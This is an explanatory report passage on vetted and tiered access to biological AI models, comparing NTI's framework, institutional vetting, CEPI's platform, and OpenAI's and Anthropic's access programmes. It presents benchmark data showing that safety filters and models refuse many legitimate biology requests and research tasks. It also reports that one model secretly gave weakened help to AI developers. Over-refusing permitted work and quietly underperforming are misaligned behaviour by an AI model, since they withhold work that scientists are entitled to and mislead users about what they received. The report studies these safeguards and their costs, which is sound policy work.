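Carter and Butchello modelled these checks on those that DNA companies run on their customers. The companies run stricter checks for sensitive orders, often requiring signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. Lighter checks are easier to justify for software because it supplies designs but no physical material. Carter and Butchello add that tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

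The checks for users "with a reason" mostly establish who those users are. None directly tests the reason, so a host that wants to know why someone needs a tool would have to add that question.

### A level 2 model in practice

Suppose a university group builds the kind of model that Carter and Butchello place at level 2. The group trained this foundation model, a large model that other people can adapt to many tasks, on a wide variety of protein sequences. It has not tested the model's designs in a laboratory. Three people want to use the model.

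A doctoral student who applies from a university email address passes the automated check and can download the weights the same day. A self-employed programmer with a private address has to explain a connection to biology, and somebody in the group has to read the explanation. Anyone can use the hosted version, even while waiting for that review or without giving a name, but nobody can download the weights anonymously.

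In an ordinary open release, such as Evo 2's, all three could download the model without giving a name. Under the framework, the university group would know who had received the weights directly from it and could warn them about a problem, but it could not see what they did with the model.

Many interviewees thought this kind of registration could reduce risk without burdening users much. But developers have to process applications for as long as the model is available, which Carter and Butchello warn could be difficult for institutions with few resources or high staff turnover. If the group also cannot afford hosting, the programmer may have to wait for access and the anonymous user gets none.

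Laboratory validation can also raise a model's level after its release. If another team shows that the university group's model produces working designs unlike known proteins, the model might belong at level 3. The group could then tighten the rules only for new users.

### The cost of running managed access

Carter and Butchello's case studies suggest that large institutions can run such checks fairly easily. One US national laboratory that develops biodefence tools already had the computers, lawyers and vetting staff it needed. It has published some of its datasets and tools in full, and will share its AI design systems with vetted collaborators. Outsiders may use its most sensitive systems, which combine AI models with laboratory experiments, only on site and under direct supervision.

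Smaller organisations find managed access harder to run. One foundation shares datasets for training biological AI tools and gives its partners a username, a password and an API key. Setting up even this simple system took significant time and legal fees, because the scientists who supply the data want different licence terms. The foundation also has to pay for hosting and worries about legal liability. It introduced the controls mainly so that contributors could publish or apply for patents before others used their data. It has little experience of vetting strangers because it has so far dealt mostly with people it already knows.

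An international vaccine collaboration faces more complicated rules. Some of its models may combine pathogen data with human genomes and commercially valuable information, and some may be subject to export controls. Another organisation, which funds and develops biological models, had released some smaller ones and was considering hosted access for others. It was writing its own licence and training materials because it had found little guidance.

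Most of these organisations also had to improvise their risk assessments. Even the well-resourced national laboratory consulted biosecurity experts ad hoc and noted that no established method existed. Without a common method, two organisations could treat similar tools differently, and neither could easily justify its decision to a journal or a rejected applicant.

Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for standard licences, publicly available rubrics for assessing risk, and tools that help staff verify users, so that each organisation doesn't have to develop its own. It is hard to say how much safety the money would buy, because three of the six organisations were still designing their systems at the time of the interviews, and the case studies provide neither total costs nor evidence that the controls had prevented misuse.

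### Letting institutions vouch for their researchers

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a system for hosted biological models similar to the one banks follow, which requires them to verify customers' identities, refuse people on sanctions lists and watch for suspicious transactions. The paper argues that software cannot reliably predict whether a newly designed protein would be harmful, so hosts should pay more attention to who is using the model.

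Their proposal has three "tiers" of protection, all of which apply to every user. A researcher first applies through an institution, which checks the person's identity, role and proposed use against its own knowledge and government exclusion lists. The host decides which institutions to trust and can set higher standards for riskier models. It then screens the model's outputs for similarities to known pathogens or hazardous functions. Finally, it monitors each user over time for behaviour that does not fit the stated purpose.

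The same output can therefore lead to different decisions. A researcher designing an influenza vaccine may have good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. If a user who claims to study mitochondria (structures that supply cells with energy) generated the same sequences, the host would investigate. A person would review such cases before the host suspended anyone.

Under NTI's framework, the developer or platform checks each applicant, while Feldman and colleagues would give most of that work to the applicant's institution. The institution knows its staff better but cannot see how they use the model. It could lose access for everyone there if it repeatedly vouched for people who caused problems, so it would have a reason to refuse unusual applicants. Feldman and colleagues expect little extra work because universities already approve grants and laboratory protocols, but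 they have not tested this.

Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of excluded people and institutions, because a user banned by one host could move to another. Shared lists would make bans effective but, like a single credential for every database, would also spread any mistake. The proposal leaves appeals to individual hosts, but hosts that share lists should agree on a common appeals process.

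Hosts could introduce the system immediately through their terms of service. Feldman and colleagues also suggest that US research agencies make institutional vetting a condition of funding, and that the government directly vet users of the riskiest models. They consider direct vetting the hardest option because it would need its own budget and staff.

Feldman and colleagues' proposal depends on hosted access, so they accept that tools within their system "must not be made open source". NTI's framework stays closer to scientific custom because it leaves very low-risk models fully open and lets vetted users download others.

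### A shared platform for vaccine research

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans to apply tiered access to an entire platform, its Pandemic Preparedness Engine. The platform would use AI agents to combine data and tools for work ranging from tracking pathogens to seeking regulatory approval for vaccines. Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that users would face stricter checks for data and tools with higher dual-use risk.

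CEPI's plan resembles NTI's framework partly because Carter worked on both. The philanthropy Sentinel Bio also supports both, so CEPI's choice of tiered access is not independent evidence that NTI's approach is right.

CEPI would use the same access system to protect human genetic data, clinical records, commercial secrets and data that countries have shared under international agreements. Users who need the platform's full range would already have to sign contracts protecting this information, and those contracts could include biosecurity terms. This would avoid a separate application for each kind of restriction. CEPI should record which rule led to each refusal. Otherwise, applicants could not tell whether CEPI had refused them for security or commercial reasons.

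CEPI's other planned safeguards include cybersecurity measures, risk assessments of the data and models, and possibly an AI agent that monitors the platform for biosecurity risks. It is working with RAND to identify how people might misuse the platform. But Carter and Olsen say technical development is "just beginning", so nobody can yet judge whether these measures will work together or how quickly researchers would get access in an outbreak.

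### Agreeing on thresholds in advance

A model's risk level can become outdated as other tools improve. In 2025, RAND and NTI brought about 25 experts together in Paris to discuss the risks of AI in biology. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, participants strongly supported "if-then" rules, under which a specific event triggers a response that decision-makers agreed on in advance. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) also calls for clear triggers for action, arguing that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

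*Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a RAND report by Berke, Haydon and colleagues (December 2026), develops this idea. It finds no existing mechanism that links safeguards to specific advances in AI-enabled technology, and no governance system that can respond to new hazards almost immediately. It therefore links hazardous capabilities of biological tools to risk thresholds, and those thresholds to policy responses. It also includes steps that policymakers can take to prepare.

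For example, a government could decide now that once any tool passes a certain test, hosts of similar tools must check users' projects as well as their identities. A developer would then find it harder to argue for weaker rules just as its own product passed the test. RAND's Steph Guerra told Owens that AI has yet to cross most of the dangerous thresholds. If that is right, there may still be time to agree on responses.

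If-then rules depend on someone running the right tests soon enough. A false alarm could restrict useful research, and failing to notice that a model has crossed a threshold would leave the old rules in place. Hosts could tighten access within hours of a positive result, but governments that want thresholds to apply to open-weight models need to set them low enough to act before release.

### Who counts as a legitimate user

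Most of these proposals use institutional affiliation as evidence of legitimacy. Affiliation shows that somebody is accountable for a user, but it is much weaker evidence of the user's intentions. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded government could set up a front institution, and that a genuine employee could misuse a model slowly enough to avoid attention. They expect their system to be most effective against people acting alone.

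As with access to data, checks on affiliation favour established institutions. Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often disadvantage people at newer, poorer or less conventional organisations, particularly in the Global South. Small differences in how each applicant is treated can have a large effect across a whole system.

Suppose 9,000 researchers from well-known institutions and 1,000 from little-known ones apply for a model, all for legitimate purposes. If the host wrongly refuses 1% of the first group and 15% of the second, it turns away 90 people from well-known institutions and 150 from little-known ones. Researchers from little-known institutions would then make up 10% of legitimate applicants but more than 60% of wrongful refusals. If five other applicants intended harm and the checks stopped three of them, the host would have refused 80 legitimate researchers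 for each dangerous applicant it stopped. These numbers are invented, but in practice legitimate applicants will probably far outnumber dangerous ones. Hosts should therefore respond to a failed check by asking for more information before refusing anyone.

Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees also wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than automated checks to evaluate applications. Another called for free or low-cost access for all legitimate users. Feldman and colleagues propose letting institutions sponsor independent researchers, though this would help only those who already have contacts at an institution.

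CEPI wants to define clear, objective criteria for trusted users in advance. At a workshop CEPI held in Nairobi in March 2026 with the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa, participants also wanted decisions about these users to take account of local circumstances. These aims can conflict, because fixed criteria make decisions predictable but leave less room for unusual cases. A host could reconcile them by publishing its criteria, accepting several kinds of evidence for each, and letting applicants appeal to someone who did not make the original decision.

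Some legitimate researchers may not want to identify themselves at all. One interviewee told Carter and Butchello that scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if others learned what they were studying. A platform could reduce this fear by keeping little information about users and limiting who can see it, but that would also make misuse harder to trace.

### Leaked weights

A ban on sharing is as hard to enforce as other licence terms, and the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who have copies. If each recipient has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, deliberately or through poor security, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 recipients (1 − 0.999^20) and about 63% with 1,000.

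This invented example supports limiting level 4 models to a few people with specific projects. Registration protects a popular level 2 model much less, because the model might have thousands of recipients who may pass it on to other legitimate users. Registration can slow the model's spread and discourage casual misuse, but the developer should assume that an unrestricted copy will eventually appear. A model therefore does not belong at level 2 if its public release would be intolerable.

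Protected computing environments are a stronger remedy, but the host would have to pay for the computing and let users run their own code without exposing the model.

### Who would run and pay for a platform

Many small developers could avoid these tasks if a shared platform checked users and hosted models for them. Carter and Butchello suggest two kinds. An existing research collaboration could serve its own members, which suits riskier models because the organisers already have information about the people and their projects. An independent platform could serve a wider public and host many lower-risk tools, so that users could compare them easily.

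National laboratories have the necessary staff and computers, but some scientists in other countries might not want to depend on a US government platform. A nonprofit organisation might be easier to trust but would need reliable funding. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures, and NTI has called on US government funders to support such platforms. A research grant that paid only to build a platform would not be enough, because a platform also has running costs.

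When NTI launched the framework, it promised only to "explore the possibility" of building a demonstration platform. A month later, Yassif wrote that NTI would work with partners to develop one.

Several existing services have parts of what the framework needs. Hugging Face, a widely used website for sharing AI models, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model. Galaxy gives researchers easy access to biological software, while companies such as Tamarind Bio and Neurosnap sell access to biological AI tools through simple interfaces. These services were not set up to reduce biosecurity risks, but their developers could add stronger checks to systems that scientists already use.

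OpenAI has promised to restrict GPT-Rosalind to vetted users. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues suggest that the Frontier Model Forum coordinate a trusted-access programme across several companies for the most sophisticated biological models.

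## Staged release and vetted access at AI companies

Staged release means opening a model to more people step by step, with checks between the steps. The practice became well known in 2019 through GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that produced unusually fluent text for its time. OpenAI announced the model in February but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not reverse any of these steps, because each one published a model's weights. In 2026, the companies that restrict biological abilities in their best general-purpose models host those models instead of publishing the weights, so they can widen access and later narrow it.

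### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, its language model for the life sciences, in April 2026 for approved business customers in the United States. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), customers had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, maintain their own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI also released a free add-on, without these restrictions, that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biological databases and tools.

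GPT-Rosalind was capable enough that restricting access to it was plausibly justified. In a test with the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, the best of the model's ten attempts ranked above the 95th percentile of human experts at predicting what RNA sequences do, and around the 84th percentile at designing them. The best of ten overstates how well the model typically does on a single attempt, but a user could also make ten attempts.

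In May, OpenAI opened a second access route for people who work on defences against disease. The programme, described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, sponsors access for selected developers and helps them build tools for tasks such as modelling epidemics and detecting outbreaks early. One of the first developers in the programme, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, makes software that checks DNA orders for dangerous functions, including in novel designs. OpenAI also extended access to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions, and to CEPI, a vaccine funder that is planning its own tiered platform.

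Rosalind Biodefense gives defenders a way to use the extra time that a slow release provides. It accepted applicants from any country while ordinary customers still had to be in the United States. But it gave defenders no head start over the American drug companies, which had been able to use the model since April.

In early June, about seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI updated GPT-Rosalind and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk was among the new users. OpenAI also offered to manage a workspace for qualified organisations that had no Enterprise contract, the kind it offers large customers.

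OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company made the June version by training its general-purpose model GPT-5.5 further. The results in OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* suggest that the extra training made a modest difference:

| OpenAI's test | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| Genomics and quantitative biology | 21.6% | 20.4% |
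| Help with real laboratory protocols | 63.2% | 55.8% |

If these scores reflect real ability, vetted customers got a model only slightly more capable than the general-purpose one. Much of the benefit of approval may come from what the model is allowed to answer, since OpenAI gives GPT-Rosalind its own biological safeguards.

OpenAI ended the research preview on 11 September and introduced published prices on 5 October. When it announced the June and September expansions, it did not report how many applicants it had refused or whether any approved customer had misused the model. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the early stages were a real test or only made applicants wait.

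### Tiers and user controls

OpenAI now divides GPT-Rosalind into two tiers, described in *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and an organisation with Discovery access must pass a further review to get Research access. OpenAI introduced the newest version, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, in autumn 2026 and offers it only to a limited set of organisations in the Research tier.

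OpenAI vets Research customers more than lower-tier customers but monitors them less. The proposed frameworks from NTI and from Bloomfield and colleagues instead add controls as the risk rises. OpenAI's approach suits scientists whose legitimate work would constantly set off alarms. But it makes a vetting mistake more serious, because an organisation that OpenAI wrongly admits to the Research tier gets both the stronger model and the lighter supervision.

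After OpenAI approves an organisation, a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and prices. Administrators then add only the scientists who should have the model, and OpenAI tells Enterprise customers to leave it switched off for everyone else. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind Research is off by default for the first two weeks so that administrators can decide who needs it. Customers with separate approval can build internal tools through the API, but they may not put the model into a product for outsiders or share their credentials.

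These controls limit the model's spread inside a large company. They do little to stop an authorised scientist from misusing it, so OpenAI depends on its own monitoring and on the customer to oversee its own staff.

Laboratories at US universities can apply through a separate Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes free places but no API access. The principal investigator (the scientist who runs the laboratory) or a designated lead must apply. A university email address is not enough to qualify, and OpenAI warns that one approval does not automatically cover every department or laboratory.

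### Trusted access to OpenAI's ordinary models

OpenAI has a separate access tier for organisations that want to use its general-purpose models for biology. The application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, requires applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work, supervised teaching and due diligence on life-science businesses. The form does not specify which safeguards OpenAI relaxes for approved users.

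OpenAI asks applicants for vetted access to confirm that they have ways for staff to report misconduct, controls on insider threats such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for those threats and oversees use of the programme. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect unauthorised access or misuse. They must also report changes to the information in their application, and they bear the cost if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms. OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund, "in its sole discretion".

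This is close to Feldman and colleagues' proposal that institutions vouch for their own researchers. It gives customers a strong reason to supervise their staff, but it works best in organisations that already have people to do this, such as drug companies with compliance departments. A start-up with five employees might name its founder to watch for insider threats, which would provide little independent oversight.

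### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public in June 2026, although it believed that the underlying model's abilities in research biology and cybersecurity posed a substantial risk. It added safety classifiers that block requests in those areas, rather than restricting the whole model to vetted users. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had deliberately tuned the classifiers to be stricter than would be ideal.

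When the classifier flags a biology request to Fable, a less capable model from the Opus series usually answers it instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The classifier checks the user's message and everything else Fable reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. The user sees a notice of the switch, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus unless the user switches back, in which case the same safeguards apply. The switch is automatic in Claude's apps, but developers who use the API have to configure it.

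At launch, biology questions that Fable blocked went to Opus 4.8, and Constellation Research quoted Anthropic as expecting it to answer most of them helpfully. Anthropic later switched biology requests to the newer Opus 5. A fallback is clearly better than a refusal for a student with an ordinary question, but it is less useful to a scientist who chose Fable because Opus could not do the job.

The notice at least lets researchers know which model to name in a paper. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 had another restriction without such a notice, under which people developing AI received deliberately weakened help. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but critics objected that users should be told when a tool won't do what they ask. A biologist who unknowingly received weakened help could not tell whether a disappointing result came from the science or the safeguard.

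Anthropic started with a very broad biology classifier because developing a precise one would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months. This gave the public the model sooner, but much of the disruption fell on biologists. In August the company narrowed the classifier so that it interrupted far fewer elementary and medical questions, but requests about life-science research and development still went to Opus. Later that month Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions but kept biology and chemistry researchers on the Opus models.

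### The Life Sciences Verification Program

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which only vetted users can access. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the two differ only in their safeguards. The new Life Sciences Verification Program lets life-science professionals use Mythos with safeguards that permit professional research and development. The model's other safeguards stay in place, and a separate programme covers cybersecurity.

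Protein design gives an idea of what vetted scientists gain. Nearly 50% of Mythos 5.1's designs for 12 targets bound their target in laboratory tests, well above the rates in Anthropic's August experiment. For three targets, Mythos's designs bound ten times as tightly as the best entries in earlier public competitions. Fable 5.1 has the same underlying ability, but the classifier sends protein design work to Opus.

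Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to biological capabilities in different ways. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind extra biological training that its public models lack. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so classifiers are the only barrier between the public and Mythos's full biological abilities, but Anthropic can change what is restricted without training another model and give newly approved scientists the full version immediately. OpenAI's trusted access for mainline models similarly changes what approved organisations may do without giving them a specialised model.

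Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by late August. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by IntuitionLabs, which advises life-science businesses, quotes Anthropic's early September description of the programme as an "invite-only beta". Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point. By November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, life scientists could apply to the programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

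The US government helps decide who gets access. Earlier in 2026, Mythos 5 became unavailable to customers, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organisations only after the government lifted export controls and approved the move. Anthropic was also coordinating with the government on when to admit more organisations in the US and abroad, so a foreign laboratory could meet Anthropic's requirements and still have to wait for the US government.

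By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos users for 30 days for safety monitoring. This could deter a drug company that does not want details of an unpatented molecule on someone else's servers. Anthropic is introducing a system in which the customer stores the records and automated checks run on the customer's side. By default, the customer rather than Anthropic would carry out any human review. This protects trade secrets, but an organisation would be investigating its own employees.

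Anthropic also has to keep checking that the fallback model is safe enough, because the Opus models are improving quickly. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model, scored 79.1% on one protein-design test. Two months later, Opus 5.5, from the supposedly weaker series, scored 82.6% when Anthropic tested it without safeguards. Opus 5.5, which was available by November, has safeguards too, and Anthropic sends the requests they block to an even less capable model. But as Opus catches up, sending requests to it adds less protection, and more depends on Opus's own safeguards.

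### Who gets in

The three programmes differ mainly in whom they admit and who supervises the users.

| | GPT-Rosalind | OpenAI's trusted access for mainline models | Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Organisations worldwide that do legitimate research and have suitable controls; US university laboratories through the academic plan | Organisations whose biology research fits their mission | Life-science professionals and organisations that pass vetting; at first only US organisations |
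| What approval unlocks | Specialised models, with different safeguards in each tier | General-purpose models for approved biology work | Mythos models, with safeguards that permit professional research |
| Monitoring | OpenAI monitors use, more strictly in Discovery than in Research | The customer oversees its users and reports suspected misuse within 24 hours | Anthropic keeps data for 30 days by default |
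| Who decides | OpenAI; the customer's administrators then add users | OpenAI | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government |
| Appeal after a refusal | No formal appeal; applicants can follow the decision notice or contact support | The terms provide none | The launch announcement mentions none |

Google DeepMind's affiliation check for the AlphaFold 3 weights separates companies from universities, but it is a poor way to judge whom a developer can trust with dual-use biology.

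Suppose three scientists wanted access to the restricted abilities in September 2026. The first works for a Danish drug company, which could apply to both of OpenAI's programmes but not yet to Anthropic's. The second is a doctoral student at an American university, who could not apply for GPT-Rosalind individually and would need the head of the laboratory to apply. The third studies outbreaks at a small institute in Kenya. OpenAI's academic plan excludes the institute, so it would have to meet the same kind of governance and security conditions as the drug company or ask for sponsorship through Rosalind Biodefense.

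A scientist with no institution would have even fewer options. OpenAI's programmes admit organisations, although Anthropic has also referred to vetted individuals. Excluding unaffiliated people is probably right when someone wants to study a dangerous pathogen alone at home, but it is harder to defend when a retired epidemiologist wants to reanalyse old outbreak data.

Refused applicants have little recourse. OpenAI advises them to follow the instructions in the decision notice and contact support if the next step is unclear, and warns that reapplying does not guarantee approval. IBBIS, a small nonprofit, already gives refused applicants its reasons and a chance to reply. Companies can normally choose their customers, and an appeals process takes time and staff, but OpenAI and Anthropic could afford to give reasons and hear replies too, and their decisions affect far more scientists.

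### Evaluating the vetted version separately

Vetted access, which developers usually describe as a safeguard, also gives more skilled people a more permissive model. In October 2026, researchers at the nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) pointed out in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* that evaluations of biological risk have concentrated on the standard public version of a model. They argued that trusted-access programmes may materially change the risk but receive less consistent attention. Evaluating these programmes is the first of the paper's five priorities for developers.

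A vetted version of a model could be safer or more dangerous than the public one. In an invented example, ten million people use the public version, ten of them intend serious harm, and safeguards limit each one's added chance of success to one in a million. The total added risk is about 10 in a million. The vetted version has 5,000 users, with a 1 in 50 chance that one of them intends harm. That person would be a trained biologist with looser safeguards, so the added chance of success is 1 in 1,000. The added risk is 1/50 × 1/1,000, or 20 in a million, which is twice that of the public version even though the group is 2,000 times smaller.

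If better vetting cut the chance of admitting such a person to 1 in 500, the added risk would fall to 2 in a million, and the vetted version would be safer. A developer that tests only the public version does not learn how well its vetting works or how much the looser safeguards would help an expert.

Anthropic tested how far Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer restrictions, could help someone create chemical or biological weapons. One exercise paired PhD biologists with AI experts. Anthropic found the model more capable than Mythos 5 but below the next risk tier in its safety policy, so it kept the same safeguards. For its Rosalind models, OpenAI publishes separate system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. The June card covers GPT-Rosalind-5.5, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6.

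To evaluate its access programme as well as its model's abilities, a company would need to measure how often staff approve applications they should have refused, how quickly it notices that someone has taken over a customer's account, and whether customers actually report misuse within 24 hours. Anthropic has particular reason to measure these, given its September findings about state actors.

GovAI also wants developers to monitor biological risk after release, report incidents, and decide in advance how they will respond when a model crosses a capability threshold. A single evaluation at launch would soon be out of date. Between April and the autumn of 2026, OpenAI opened GPT-Rosalind to the rest of the world and released two new versions. A study of the original programme would therefore have missed both the model available at the end of the year and most of the organisations that could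 apply to use it.

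## What restrictions cost legitimate researchers

Every safeguard stops some people who mean no harm. Researchers have measured this mainly in general-purpose models, because few biological AI models have safeguards to test. Several teams published measurements in 2026, and their results depend heavily on the tasks they gave the models.

### The BioTIER test

A safeguard can fail by allowing a request it should block or by blocking one it should allow. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that SecureBio built to measure both errors. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, and each went through three rounds of expert review.

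| Group | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow set of the highest-risk topics | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology: harmless questions, some of them close to risky topics | 144 | Everyone |

SecureBio ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers. A model's refuse score is the percentage of the 398 catastrophe-avoidance and dual-use prompts that it declines, and its permit score is the percentage of the 144 related-biology prompts that it answers. A response that gives the user what they asked for counts as an answer even if it includes warnings.

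BioTIER's scoring assumes the user is an unverified member of the public. A model with perfect scores would therefore refuse all 149 dual-use prompts from a virologist without special access. Those refusals count as successes, so the permit score leaves out much of what the virologist would lose.

Refuse scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Most permit scores were above 98%, and the low ones came almost entirely from Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. SecureBio retested four of the models on 2 July 2026, a few weeks after their first test.

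| Model | Refuse score, first test | Refuse score, July | Permit score, first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 96.4% | Not retested | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, open-weight) | 47.1% | Not retested | 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |

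No open-weight model had a higher refuse score than gpt-oss-120b. Refusals also varied between models from the same developer. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the hazardous prompts, probably because the company reserves its strongest safeguards for its most capable models.

### Whether more caution means more false alarms

Models that refused more of the hazardous prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too, but not consistently. Google raised Gemini's refuse score by 28 points with almost no change in its permit score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result from a developer's own run of BioTIER, in which the language model Beam refused 64.6% of the hazardous prompts, the second-highest share among 13 models, and answered only slightly fewer harmless ones than the others.

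Refusals of harmless prompts appear to rise steeply as models get close to refusing every hazardous one. In October 2026, xAI's newer Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the hazardous prompts and still answered about 97% of the harmless ones. Every model in the July paper that refused more than 90% of the hazardous prompts answered fewer than 90% of the harmless ones. The extra caution does reduce the number of hazardous prompts answered, from about 46 of 398 at a refusal rate of 88.5% to about four at 99%.

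Most of the harmless prompts that the strictest models refused were close to risky topics. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* therefore attributes these refusals to poor judgment at the boundary between harmless and risky requests, and calls over-refusal "a minority failure mode". A public-health microbiologist who works close to that boundary every day would notice it often, though a student of general biology might seldom do so.

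SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found much lower permit scores that autumn. On 29 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts. A week later it answered 56.7%, or about 28 more of the 144, while its refuse score stayed near 99%. Anthropic had evidently made its safeguards more precise, but the higher score was still about 20 points below the lowest in the July paper. The newer model was more capable and had stricter safeguards, so biologists who upgraded might get fewer of their questions answered.

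Grok 4.7's refuse score, by contrast, fell from 88.5% to about 80% between early October and early November, so it answered roughly 34 more of the hazardous prompts. Its permit score had little room to rise, so legitimate users gained almost nothing.

Both changes came from blocks outside the model, in the system through which users access it. A developer can change that system at any time, so a system card published at launch may describe safeguards that no longer exist. A scientist may also find that a question the model answered last month is now blocked.

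### Refusals in research tasks

Scientists want these models to do more than answer questions about biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, tested 19 models on protein design in May 2026. The researchers wrote 47 tasks in three versions that differed mainly in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a more dangerous organism, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated pathogen.

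A model's refusal rate for the riskiest group of proteins, minus its rate for harmless ones, shows how well it tells the two apart. A model that refused everything or nothing would score zero.

| Model | Refused, harmless proteins | Refused, riskiest proteins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 66.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 points |
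| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 points |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 points |

Refusals for harmless proteins more than doubled from Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7. Refusals for the riskiest proteins could not increase, because Opus 4.6 already refused every prompt about them. Not all of those refusals were successes, since the prompts described legitimate research.

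GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless questions but refused most of these harmless design tasks. A high permit score is therefore a poor guide to whether a protein engineer can use a model. Refusal rates also vary with the kind of design work. Anthropic's models refused 10% of requests to predict the structure of harmless human proteins and 84% of requests to design enzymes.

Open-weight models are not always permissive. One of them, Kimi K2.6, refused almost everything in RefusalBench, although it refused fewer than 30% of BioTIER's hazardous prompts. The difference may come from the prompts, the grading or the services each team used to access the model.

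*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer jobs with real data files. It used 61 routine tasks adapted from published studies and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. The 16 combinations of model and agent software tested refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Most combinations refused a larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

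That comparison may overstate how poorly the safeguards work in ordinary use, because the routine tasks contained many alarming words and the hazardous ones avoided them. But journals had already published the kind of work that the agents refused. Combinations that refused more hazardous tasks also refused more routine ones (correlation 0.91), which suggests that the safeguards respond more to a request's wording than to its biology. Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model could process the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

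The team came from LatchBio and American Wetware, companies that use AI agents in biology and would benefit from fewer refusals. But their concern about long tasks is sound, because one refusal can stop the whole job. Suppose an agent makes 20 harmless requests and a filter wrongly blocks 2% of such requests at random. The chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

### Why most blocked requests are harmless

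If misuse is rare, even a very accurate safety classifier will block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a model receives one million biology requests, 100 of which seek help with serious harm, and the classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. It would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, and the real rate of misuse is unknown.

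The classifier blocks 99 harmful requests. It also blocks 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 harmless requests. Of the 10,098 requests it blocks, fewer than 1% are harmful:

99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98%

Harmful requests would make up half of all blocked requests only if the classifier wrongly flagged about one harmless request in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in the example.

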